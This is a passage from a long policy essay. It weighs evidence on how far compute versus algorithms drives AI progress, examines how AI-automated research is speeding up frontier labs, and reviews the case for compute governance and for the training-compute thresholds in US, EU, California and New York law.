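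The difference would matter most if compute growth slowed. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, and conclude that METR's time horizons grow in proportion to compute growth. This matches the more pessimistic case calculated earlier, in which slower compute growth roughly tripled the doubling time. But their result depends on the model's built-in assumption that algorithms cannot improve rapidly while compute stays fixed.

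The experimental results could also reflect developers' incentives. Developers have expected their budgets to keep growing, so they have looked for methods that work well at large scale and have had little reason to look for others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, researchers might find methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

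One of their own figures supports this. They report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Training time is an imperfect measure because it also falls when programmers use the chips more efficiently, which doesn't reduce the FLOP needed. Still, the figure suggests that progress at small scale can be fast when people work on it.

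### Faster estimates of recent progress

The estimates so far are mostly based on how well a model predicts text or classifies images. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method but different units.

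They then assumed that capability = k × ln(F) + b, where F is training FLOP, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

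The estimate is very uncertain. The full range runs from 1× a year (no progress) to 50×, and one generation of Llama models alone implies about 4× while another implies about 20×. The central estimate rises to 9× if one follows the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. Ho and colleagues also did not have enough data to test whether k stays the same as algorithms improve, so they assumed that it does. Gundlach's experiments call that assumption into question.

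Their figures also imply a rough estimate of compute's share. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms would have added about 0.3 with no increase in training compute. Algorithms therefore account for slightly more than half of recent progress, and compute for most of the rest. But the estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so their share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

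Cunningham and colleagues list two further estimates that cover the whole training process, including post-training: 3.5× a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and 10× a year from Anson Ho in February 2026. The annual rates compare as follows:

| Source | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho's 2024 study | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× |
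| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction at frontier scale, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole training process | 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores | about 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Ho's 2026 estimate | Whole training process | 10× |

The higher figures mostly come from studies that include recent models and count more kinds of improvement. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023, before reasoning models, and leave out techniques that make a model more useful without reducing its error at predicting text. "Algorithmic progress" covers several quantities, so the differences in the table don't show that studies measuring the same thing got different answers. Still, a forecaster who uses 10× instead of 2.1× gets a very different date.

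Some of the improvement may come from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data, including better-filtered text and the expensive examples and exercises used in post-training. In one large study that compared datasets directly, the best new dataset made training about ten times as efficient, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

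Not all AI researchers regard compute as their main constraint. In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers, and many named talent instead. This is useful evidence about what ordinary research needs, and it counts against the idea that progress depends only on compute. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, because most AI researchers never train the largest models. Some respondents may also have named talent because they already had plenty of chips.

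### Could AI research accelerate on fixed compute?

If AI systems can do AI research, a company could soon have far more research labour than it could hire. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If the stock of chips is fixed, whether the extra labour would speed up progress depends on how well labour can replace the compute used in experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of chips. If a company responds by using twice as many chips per researcher, σ is 1. If the ratio barely changes, because every researcher needs a certain number of chips and can't use more, σ is close to 0. A standard formula for research output is

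R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × X^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

where L is research labour and X is experiment compute, each relative to its starting level. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of L × X. Holding X fixed and increasing only labour gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10× the labour | 100× the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× the output | 30× | No limit |
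| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | just under 2× | 2× |

With σ at 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the pace of research. With σ at 2, a hundredfold increase in labour would make research 30 times as fast. The debate about an "intelligence explosion" driven by software alone depends largely on which value of σ is closest to the truth.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied how leading AI companies responded to changes in the price of compute relative to labour, to estimate how easily one can replace the other. The two looked like good substitutes in one version of the analysis, but like strong complements in another that accounted for the growing size of the best models. The results differ because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If they do, a company can buy more chips every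 year and still run no more experiments than before. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

In reply to those who think compute will be a tight bottleneck, Davidson argues that estimates of σ from other industries are a poor guide, because they describe firms that keep working in roughly the same way. A company with abundant AI labour could reorganise its research around scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and testing ideas on smaller models. More efficient algorithms would also let it run more experiments on the same hardware.

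Gundlach's results weaken one part of this reply. If the most valuable innovations look modest in small models, researchers who can run only small experiments may discard them. In the experiments above, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at the easiest target was about a tenth of the advantage extrapolated to 2017 compute. But Davidson's other suggestions don't depend on small models, and researchers can look for differences in slope as well as level, as Gundlach and colleagues did.

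### How strong is the feedback loop?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes an approach that does not require a value for σ. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether a gain in AI capability speeds up research enough to produce an equally large further gain, with compute and human labour held fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of research would not guarantee it, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

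The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so the economists assume that doubling efficiency eventually takes twice the research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

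Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think was probably too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent a point. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though each new point seems to be worth more than the last.

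The calculation is rough. It assumes that gains from algorithms and compute multiply, which the same paper questions in an appendix, and it uses Ho's 2024 rate of algorithmic progress. It also leaves out a second feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. That loop is already operating, but it works by adding compute, so it doesn't help anyone estimate what AI could do with a fixed supply.

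A METR experiment points to another limit. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people have competed for some time. The agents found cheap improvements quickly but made little further progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars a run. Human contributors kept making progress, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. However, the agents' results came from a single run. OpenAI also evidently finds AI research labour worth paying for, since it said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

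### What sped up Anthropic?

The most direct public evidence so far is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That finding alone doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from compute.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal figures on training compute, headcount and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR thought this might be because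 Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up at the current pace, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. The pace roughly doubled without a matching change in the growth of training FLOP, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats training compute as a sufficient measure of progress. Compute in general may still have been important, because Anthropic also uses chips for experiments and to run the AI systems that do the research.

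In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much AI must have been helping. Training compute was still growing at its usual rate, so doubling the overall pace required algorithms to improve more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. The growth rates used earlier, 3.6× a year for compute and 3× for algorithms, give a similar answer. If compute growth stays the same, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve about 32× a year, which is 3.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

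Cotra then assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that σ is 1. Under these assumptions, research output rises with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply labour by the square of the required speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, she estimated that AI would have to multiply labour by four to nine, or perhaps ten once ideas had become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close to her estimate.

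The table above shows how much depends on σ. If σ were 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress on fixed experiment compute, which is less than Cotra's central estimate requires. So either labour can replace experiments fairly well, or Anthropic also expanded its experiments faster than before.

Tadepalli (2026) argues for the second explanation in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The argument starts from the premise that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. The post uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips used for research and development. If both inputs rise by the same factor, compute supplies 45 per cent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Attributing 45 per cent of METR's 80 per cent to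 compute would leave 44 per cent for AI labour, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Tadepalli plausibly infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, but does not measure it. Whether the extra progress counts as due to AI or to compute also depends on the definition used. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, AI caused the purchase, but the extra progress would still not have happened without the chips. METR's 80 per cent and Tadepalli's figure may partly be estimates of different things.

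According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy uses this distinction in its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is met when progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI doing research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

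Whether the acceleration can continue is even less certain. Cotra warns that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Applying the test in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a more cautious result. If AI has made research labour 12 times as productive, and labour has half the weight in research effort, then that effort has risen about 3.5-fold. The index has gained at least 16 points since early 2025, so research effort has risen by an average of at most 8 per cent per point, about half the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The recent rate could be much higher than this average, though, and the 12-fold figure is only an informal estimate.

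METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders cannot check how large a part experiment compute played in it. The finding is also compatible with progress being tightly limited when compute is fixed, because Anthropic's supply of chips is still growing.

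Better data could settle much of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, which would show whether the compute used for experiments has risen along with AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute research teams get, then compare the results. They admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

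## Why was compute chosen as a main lever of AI governance?

People began proposing to govern AI through compute before most of the evidence on algorithmic progress existed. They started by asking what a government could control, and concluded from the structure of the chip industry that it could control compute. Claims about what drives AI progress, including Sutton's, became part of the argument later.

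### From a point of control to the AI triad

Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, made an early version of the case a year before Sutton's essay. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) complained that policy reports mentioned computing power only as a trigger for recent progress in machine learning. He thought they should also cover who made the hardware and where.

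Hwang focused on hardware because a state would struggle to control the other inputs to AI. Researchers publish their methods openly, anyone can download the main software tools, and more people learn to use them every year. Advanced chips, by contrast, come from a few companies with large factories that are hard to move or hide. He expected countries that competed over AI to end up competing over chips.

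Hwang also had a reason, similar to Sutton's, to think compute would matter more in future. Developers were learning to substitute computation for data and expertise. They could train a robot arm on simulated objects instead of real ones, or have a program such as AlphaZero learn Go by playing itself, without records of human games. They could also use computation to design the neural network, which would save scarce engineers' time. But Hwang set limits that Sutton did not. He thought simulation would work only where people could build a realistic simulator, and self-play only in competitive tasks.

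Hwang warned that this point of control "may not be permanent". Researchers might find ways for systems to learn from fewer examples, or to reuse what they had learned elsewhere, and so need less compute. He added that worries about access to hardware could push people to invest in such methods, so a government that used compute to control AI might make that control less effective.

In 2020 Ben Buchanan, then at CSET, gave policymakers a simpler framework, the AI triad of data, algorithms and computing power. His paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* sums up modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The three parts aren't ranked, since a system needs all of them.

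That summer, Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American policymakers worried too much about data, which China had in abundance, and neglected compute, where the United States and its allies were ahead. The article also appeared in *Al Majalla* as *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*. To show that compute mattered, he cited OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth figure and GPT-3. He wrote that progress in AI "grinds to a halt" without fast processors, which is true, but it would also halt without data or algorithms.

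In Buchanan's argument, compute stood out because of who supplied it. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States controlled more than 90 per cent of the market for chip-making equipment, while China imported 84 per cent of its chips. The article is mostly about the leverage this created, and its argument would be almost as strong if compute were only one of three equally important inputs.

Buchanan's triad report does not mention Sutton. It uses Deep Blue to illustrate the older approach of programming in human knowledge, because chess grandmasters had supplied much of the program's chess knowledge. Sutton had used Deep Blue as his first example of computation beating human knowledge. Buchanan came to see compute as important through scaling laws instead. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said they had convinced him between 2018 and 2020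 that computing power was "the fulcrum". He joined the White House in 2021 with several colleagues who thought the same, and they helped to bring about the American chip export controls of 2022. He conceded that they could not have proved the idea in 2021.

### Heim and the bitter lesson

Lennart Heim made the connection to Sutton explicit in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series he wrote during a research fellowship at Stanford. One section reviews hypotheses that favour compute as the main driver of AI progress, starting with "The Bitter Lesson" in its own subsection. It then covers the writer Gwern Branwen's "scaling hypothesis", which holds that once researchers have a design that scales, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge simply from training bigger versions. Heim wrote that both ideas had become more plausible to him during his research, and that he would like to hear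 what AI experts thought.

In the same section he called the relative importance of compute, data and algorithms "unclear", but he thought experts agreed that compute had mattered at least as much as the other two. His evidence included a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers. Their median estimate was that there would have been 50 per cent less progress if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 over ten years, instead of the actual factor of 20.

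This effect is surprisingly large. If progress depended only on the price of hardware and rose with the logarithm of the amount of computing a dollar buys, the slower fall in price would have produced log 5 / log 20, or 54 per cent, of the actual progress, a loss of 46 per cent. The typical respondent estimated a slightly larger loss. But respondents were guessing about a hypothetical history, and some may have reasoned that cheaper hardware also helps researchers find better algorithms. If so, their answers can't be used to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms.

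Heim used an unusual argument to get from the importance of compute to policy. Developers can design an algorithm to follow human intentions and can choose less biased data, but the only thing they can change about compute is how much they use. More compute makes a system more capable and possibly more dangerous. Heim therefore guessed that nobody could use compute to make an AI system safe, and that authorities could only decide who got it.

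The third part of *Transformative AI and Compute* gives three reasons why governing AI through compute might be feasible: large computing facilities take up a lot of space, use a lot of energy and water, and rely on chips from a concentrated supply chain. Heim also noticed that people working on AI governance agreed more about compute than about other inputs. They broadly wanted to keep compute from less cautious developers, though they had not settled on specific policies.

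None of those three reasons depends on the bitter lesson. Data centres would be just as large and chip factories just as few even if better algorithms had produced most of the progress in AI. Sutton's essay gave Heim a reason to want control over compute, but the argument that compute could be controlled was based on features of the hardware.

### The two claims of the 2024 paper

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gave the fullest version of the argument. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, and included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The paper argued that compute is crucial to frontier models and, separately, that governments can feasibly monitor and restrict it.

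To argue that compute is important, they began with Sutton's "influential essay". They treated the history it recounts as qualitative evidence, then turned to scaling laws, which they called "a way of quantifying Sutton's 'Bitter Lesson'". In the same sentence, they said that scaling laws also show the importance of better algorithms, because error falls faster with added compute when the algorithm is better.

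Scaling laws quantify the bitter lesson only loosely, because each law describes a single method, while Sutton was comparing methods. Gundlach's comparison of Transformers with LSTMs comes closer to testing Sutton's claim. Sastry and colleagues treated his advice about choosing methods as evidence of the value of compute. There may well be good evidence of that value, but it comes from the scaling laws, and Sutton adds little to it.

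The paper also cites developers' behaviour as evidence that compute matters. Training compute had grown 350 million-fold in 13 years, much faster than chip performance per dollar, so developers must have thought the extra compute worth paying for. Even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders of chips. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3 either had plenty of compute or had received large grants from organisations that did. This last observation is the most useful for governance because it concerns who could enter the field. However, a footnote adds that researchers invented the Transformer with roughly the amounts of data and compute already available, so the shortage of chips that kept people from building the largest models did not prevent that advance.

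The claim that governments can control compute rests on four properties:

- Detectability: large-scale AI needs facilities that are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the American government failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.
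- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Nothing comparable exists for talent, since citation counts say little about how good a researcher is.
- Supply chain concentration: one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

Sastry and colleagues graded the four inputs to AI on each property:

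| Input | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to measure | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Compute gets the top grade on every criterion, and no other input gets it on any. The grades are judgements, and some need qualification. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what it is computing, and most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI. The grade for concentration has held up well. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as finding that American companies accounted for 96 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone for 67 per cent. These shares evidently count chips by designer rather than owner, since Nvidia sells most of its chips to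 others.

The table ranks the inputs by how easily a government could control them. It has no column for their importance, so it doesn't show how much that control would change.

Sastry and colleagues also gave two reasons for governments to regulate inputs, even though most product regulation concerns harmful uses. First, a finished model runs on far less hardware than it took to train, so once someone steals or publishes it, regulators will struggle to find every copy. Second, a model could do great harm through very little use, for instance by designing a pathogen whose recipe then spreads. Both are good reasons to act before a dangerous model exists, but they don't by themselves favour compute over other early measures the paper lists, such as safety tests or rules about a developer's methods.

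### How important does a lever have to be?

Compute could account for a modest share of AI progress and still be a good place to intervene, as long as frontier developers need large amounts of it. Sastry and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers some of the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. Controlling those ingredients is useful even if obtaining them isn't the hardest step, provided that nobody can make the weapons without them.

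How important compute must be for the argument to work depends on the policy. Sastry and colleagues discuss three policy uses for compute, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility, or knowing who is developing advanced AI, depends least on the bitter lesson. It requires only that frontier training leave a trace large enough for regulators to notice, which would be true even if algorithms had produced most of the progress. Judging how capable the resulting model is also requires training compute to be a good proxy for capability. Legal thresholds based on training compute depend directly on that assumption.

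Allocation means steering AI by changing who gets compute, for example by giving university researchers time on public supercomputers. Its effect depends heavily on how important compute is relative to other inputs. If a laboratory is short of engineers, extra chips will sit idle, and Sastry and colleagues accept that recipients of compute need skilled people to use it. Many of the researchers in CSET's survey named talent as their main constraint, which suggests that a lack of skilled people does limit what allocation can achieve.

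Enforcement requires the strongest version of the claim that compute is a bottleneck. Some proposals would physically limit how many chips can work together, or let regulators disable chips remotely. These measures prevent a dangerous training run only if the developer can't get the same result with less compute. Sastry and colleagues called these ideas highly speculative, mainly because nobody had shown that the technology would work.

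Restricting an input that is important but not decisive can still delay a developer. Suppose a government limits one developer to a tenth of the leaders' compute, and that this developer learns of new algorithms as soon as the leaders do. If both sides' effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the developer trails the leaders by log 10 / log g years.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Delay with a tenth of the compute | Delay with a hundredth |
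|---|---|---|
| 3.6× (the rate Cotra and Davidson expected) | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 10.7× (the measured rate) | 1.0 year | 1.9 years |

The faster algorithms improve, the less a given advantage in compute delays a restricted developer. The delay would be longer if leaders kept their methods secret, or if new methods worked best at large scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggest they do. It would be shorter if the restricted developer could copy a finished model. In each case the restriction only postpones a capability. Buchanan took a similar view of America's lead over China when he told ChinaTalk that it provides time, and "if we don't use that time, we get zero points".

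None of the three uses requires the sufficiency claim. A government can want to identify or slow down those training large models without believing that enough compute would produce human-level AI. Buchanan said that officials justified the 2022 chip controls by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking before they considered very powerful AI, and that the policy made sense without any assumption about AGI.

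Many policymakers nonetheless came to hold a much stronger belief than Sastry and colleagues argued for, one much closer to the sufficiency claim. The New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a "now-common understanding" among policymakers that the path to advanced AI is through scale. As an example of how deeply this belief had taken hold, the institute cites a 2024 report by a US congressional commission, which recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

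### What the authors conceded

Sastry and colleagues focused on deep learning, which needs far more compute than some other AI techniques, such as classical planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions from explicit rules. They wrote in a footnote that this focus "admittedly biases our analysis toward the conclusion that compute is important". They defended it on the grounds that deep learning was behind almost all the systems that policymakers were worried about.

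The defence is reasonable for policy in 2024, when a regulator had to deal with the systems that existed. It works less well for a regime meant to last for decades. If a technique that needed little compute overtook deep learning, almost none of the paper's evidence would apply to it, and the equipment for monitoring large data centres would be in the wrong places.

Some dangerous systems may already need little compute. The paper gives the example of specialised AI for military use, and warns more generally about narrow models with dangerous capabilities. It describes training compute as a good rough guide to the risk from general-purpose frontier models, but not necessarily from narrow ones. Other kinds of regulation would therefore have to cover the risks that compute governance misses.

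They also acknowledged that control over chips is blunt. No mechanism on a chip can distinguish "good AI" from "bad AI". Heim had made the same point earlier when he said that a developer can only have more compute or less. Restrictions could also invade privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power in the governments and companies that decide who gets chips. The authors therefore recommended exempting small-scale computing and regularly reviewing which hardware the rules should cover. They disagreed about which of the policies, if any, would be desirable.

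The most far-reaching concession is that compute is a promising lever largely because of "empirical factors that could change". The supply chain could become less concentrated, developers may learn to train large models across many small sites, and the price of computation is certain to change.

### Can compute be both cheap and scarce?

Sutton's lesson depends on computation getting cheaper, but compute governance depends on frontier compute staying scarce. These conditions are partly compatible because computation can get cheaper while chip production becomes more concentrated. Buchanan cited what he called Moore's second law, that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. By 2020, a new factory could cost more than $20 billion. Computation gets cheaper partly because companies build these increasingly expensive factories, which fewer and fewer of them can afford. But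 this concentration gives governments leverage only over new chips. Older chips stay in circulation, and consumer chips, which most proposals deliberately exempt, keep getting faster.

Sastry and colleagues called some compute "ungovernable", meaning that controls on it would either fail or cause unjustified collateral damage. As hardware and algorithms improve, ungovernable compute will be enough for increasingly capable systems.

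The best reply is that the frontier moves up as costs fall. The companies with the most chips benefit from cheaper computation and better algorithms too, and use them to train something more capable. Rates given earlier show how this might work. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the cost of matching a given model falls 4.5-fold a year. Meanwhile, spending on the largest training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year. Starting from a frontier model that costs $100 million to train, constant rates give:

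| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | Cost of the latest frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $22 million | $350 million |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $4.3 billion |
| 5 | $54,000 | $53 billion |

After five years, a small business could afford the original model, but only a handful of organisations could afford the newest one. Sutton's premise and the bottleneck claim are both true in this example because they concern different models.

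Recent evidence supports the reply. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, argues that a country with more compute can train the most advanced systems, deploy them widely and run the experiments that lead to better methods. CNAS (2025) expected these advantages to reinforce one another, making it increasingly hard for others to catch up. Demand has also kept chips scarce. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had become "a binding constraint" on the growth of AI computing, because manufacturers need years to add capacity. It warned that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists, so computation has recently been getting harder for some buyers to afford.

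The reply fails when a fixed level of ability is dangerous. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon can still do so after companies have built something better. In the table, the cost of matching such a model falls below $1.1 million within about three years, whatever happens at the frontier. A moving frontier therefore helps a country stay ahead of its rivals much more than it helps prevent everyone from having a particular capability.

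It also fails if the frontier stops advancing. Nobody can increase spending 3.5-fold a year for long, and the $53 billion training run in the last row is hard to imagine as routine. If leaders' budgets level off while costs keep falling, developers with growing budgets will catch up. The same would happen if extra compute stopped producing much extra ability, or if someone found a way to build frontier systems without the extra compute, as Sutton is trying to do at Oak Lab. A thief who copies a finished model avoids the training cost.

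For dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, Sastry and colleagues suggested using the delay before others reach that level. Whoever has the most compute will usually get there first, and could spend the next few years building defences, such as software that finds security flaws before attackers do. The plan is sensible where defence is possible, but it depends on the leading developers recognising the danger early and devoting scarce chips to work that may earn them nothing. It also depends on everyone else installing the defences before the attack becomes affordable, and more compute speeds up building defences but not installing them.

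## What do laws with compute thresholds assume?

A compute threshold is a number of training FLOP above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Compute is easy to count, but the count is useful to a legislator only if it reflects what the model can do. These laws therefore assume the proxy claim, that training compute is a good measure of capability.

How much a law with a compute threshold relies on the bitter lesson depends on the threshold's purpose. A law that banned or restricted every model above the threshold would need compute to be a very good proxy for danger. A law that uses the threshold to decide who must report to the government and examine their models can work with a worse proxy, because later tests will clear the harmless models it catches by mistake. But nobody has to examine a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so even a reporting law assumes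 that such models are unlikely to be dangerous.

### Four laws and two numbers

The best-known thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security measures and safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
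| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Publish safety information and report critical incidents, with further duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
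| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 operations | Broadly similar to California's | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's order was mainly a reporting rule. It required the Secretary of Commerce to replace its compute thresholds with better technical conditions and keep those up to date, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations by July 2024, whereas several models had probably passed the EU's threshold.

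The AI Act's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria that include its data, capabilities and number of users.

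*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) calls for this. ESM3 is a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold but ten times the American order's threshold for biological models. Lawyers disagree about how far the capability test goes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk.

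The American state laws have no comparable way to designate a model below the compute threshold. The bill New York's legislature first passed added two cost thresholds. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million, and it also covered models distilled from them (trained on a larger model's outputs) at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

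### Which laws give a reason?

*Recital 111* of the AI Act justifies the use of training compute by calling it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force. This is a modest form of the claim that compute is a proxy for capabilities. The recital offers no evidence for setting the threshold at 10^25, and the Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary.

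A second, practical reason is that developers know before they start training a large model that it will cross the threshold, because they have to plan the training and allocate the compute in advance. *Recital 112*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, uses this to justify early notification, at the latest two weeks after a developer knows that a model will meet the requirement. This argument would hold even if compute were a poor guide to capability.

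The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) later added a lower threshold to help developers work out whether the Act's basic duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, apply to them. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold uses compute as a proxy for a model's generality rather than its danger. The Commission explains that 10^23 FLOP is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, and it checked the number against eight models that had used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

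The executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations without explaining the number. SB 53 and the RAISE Act adopted the same number, also without deriving it from evidence about risk. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. Only the AI Act gives reasons for using compute as a measure, and none of the four laws justifies its threshold.

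### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the language model developer Cohere at the time, made this lack of justification central to her case against thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

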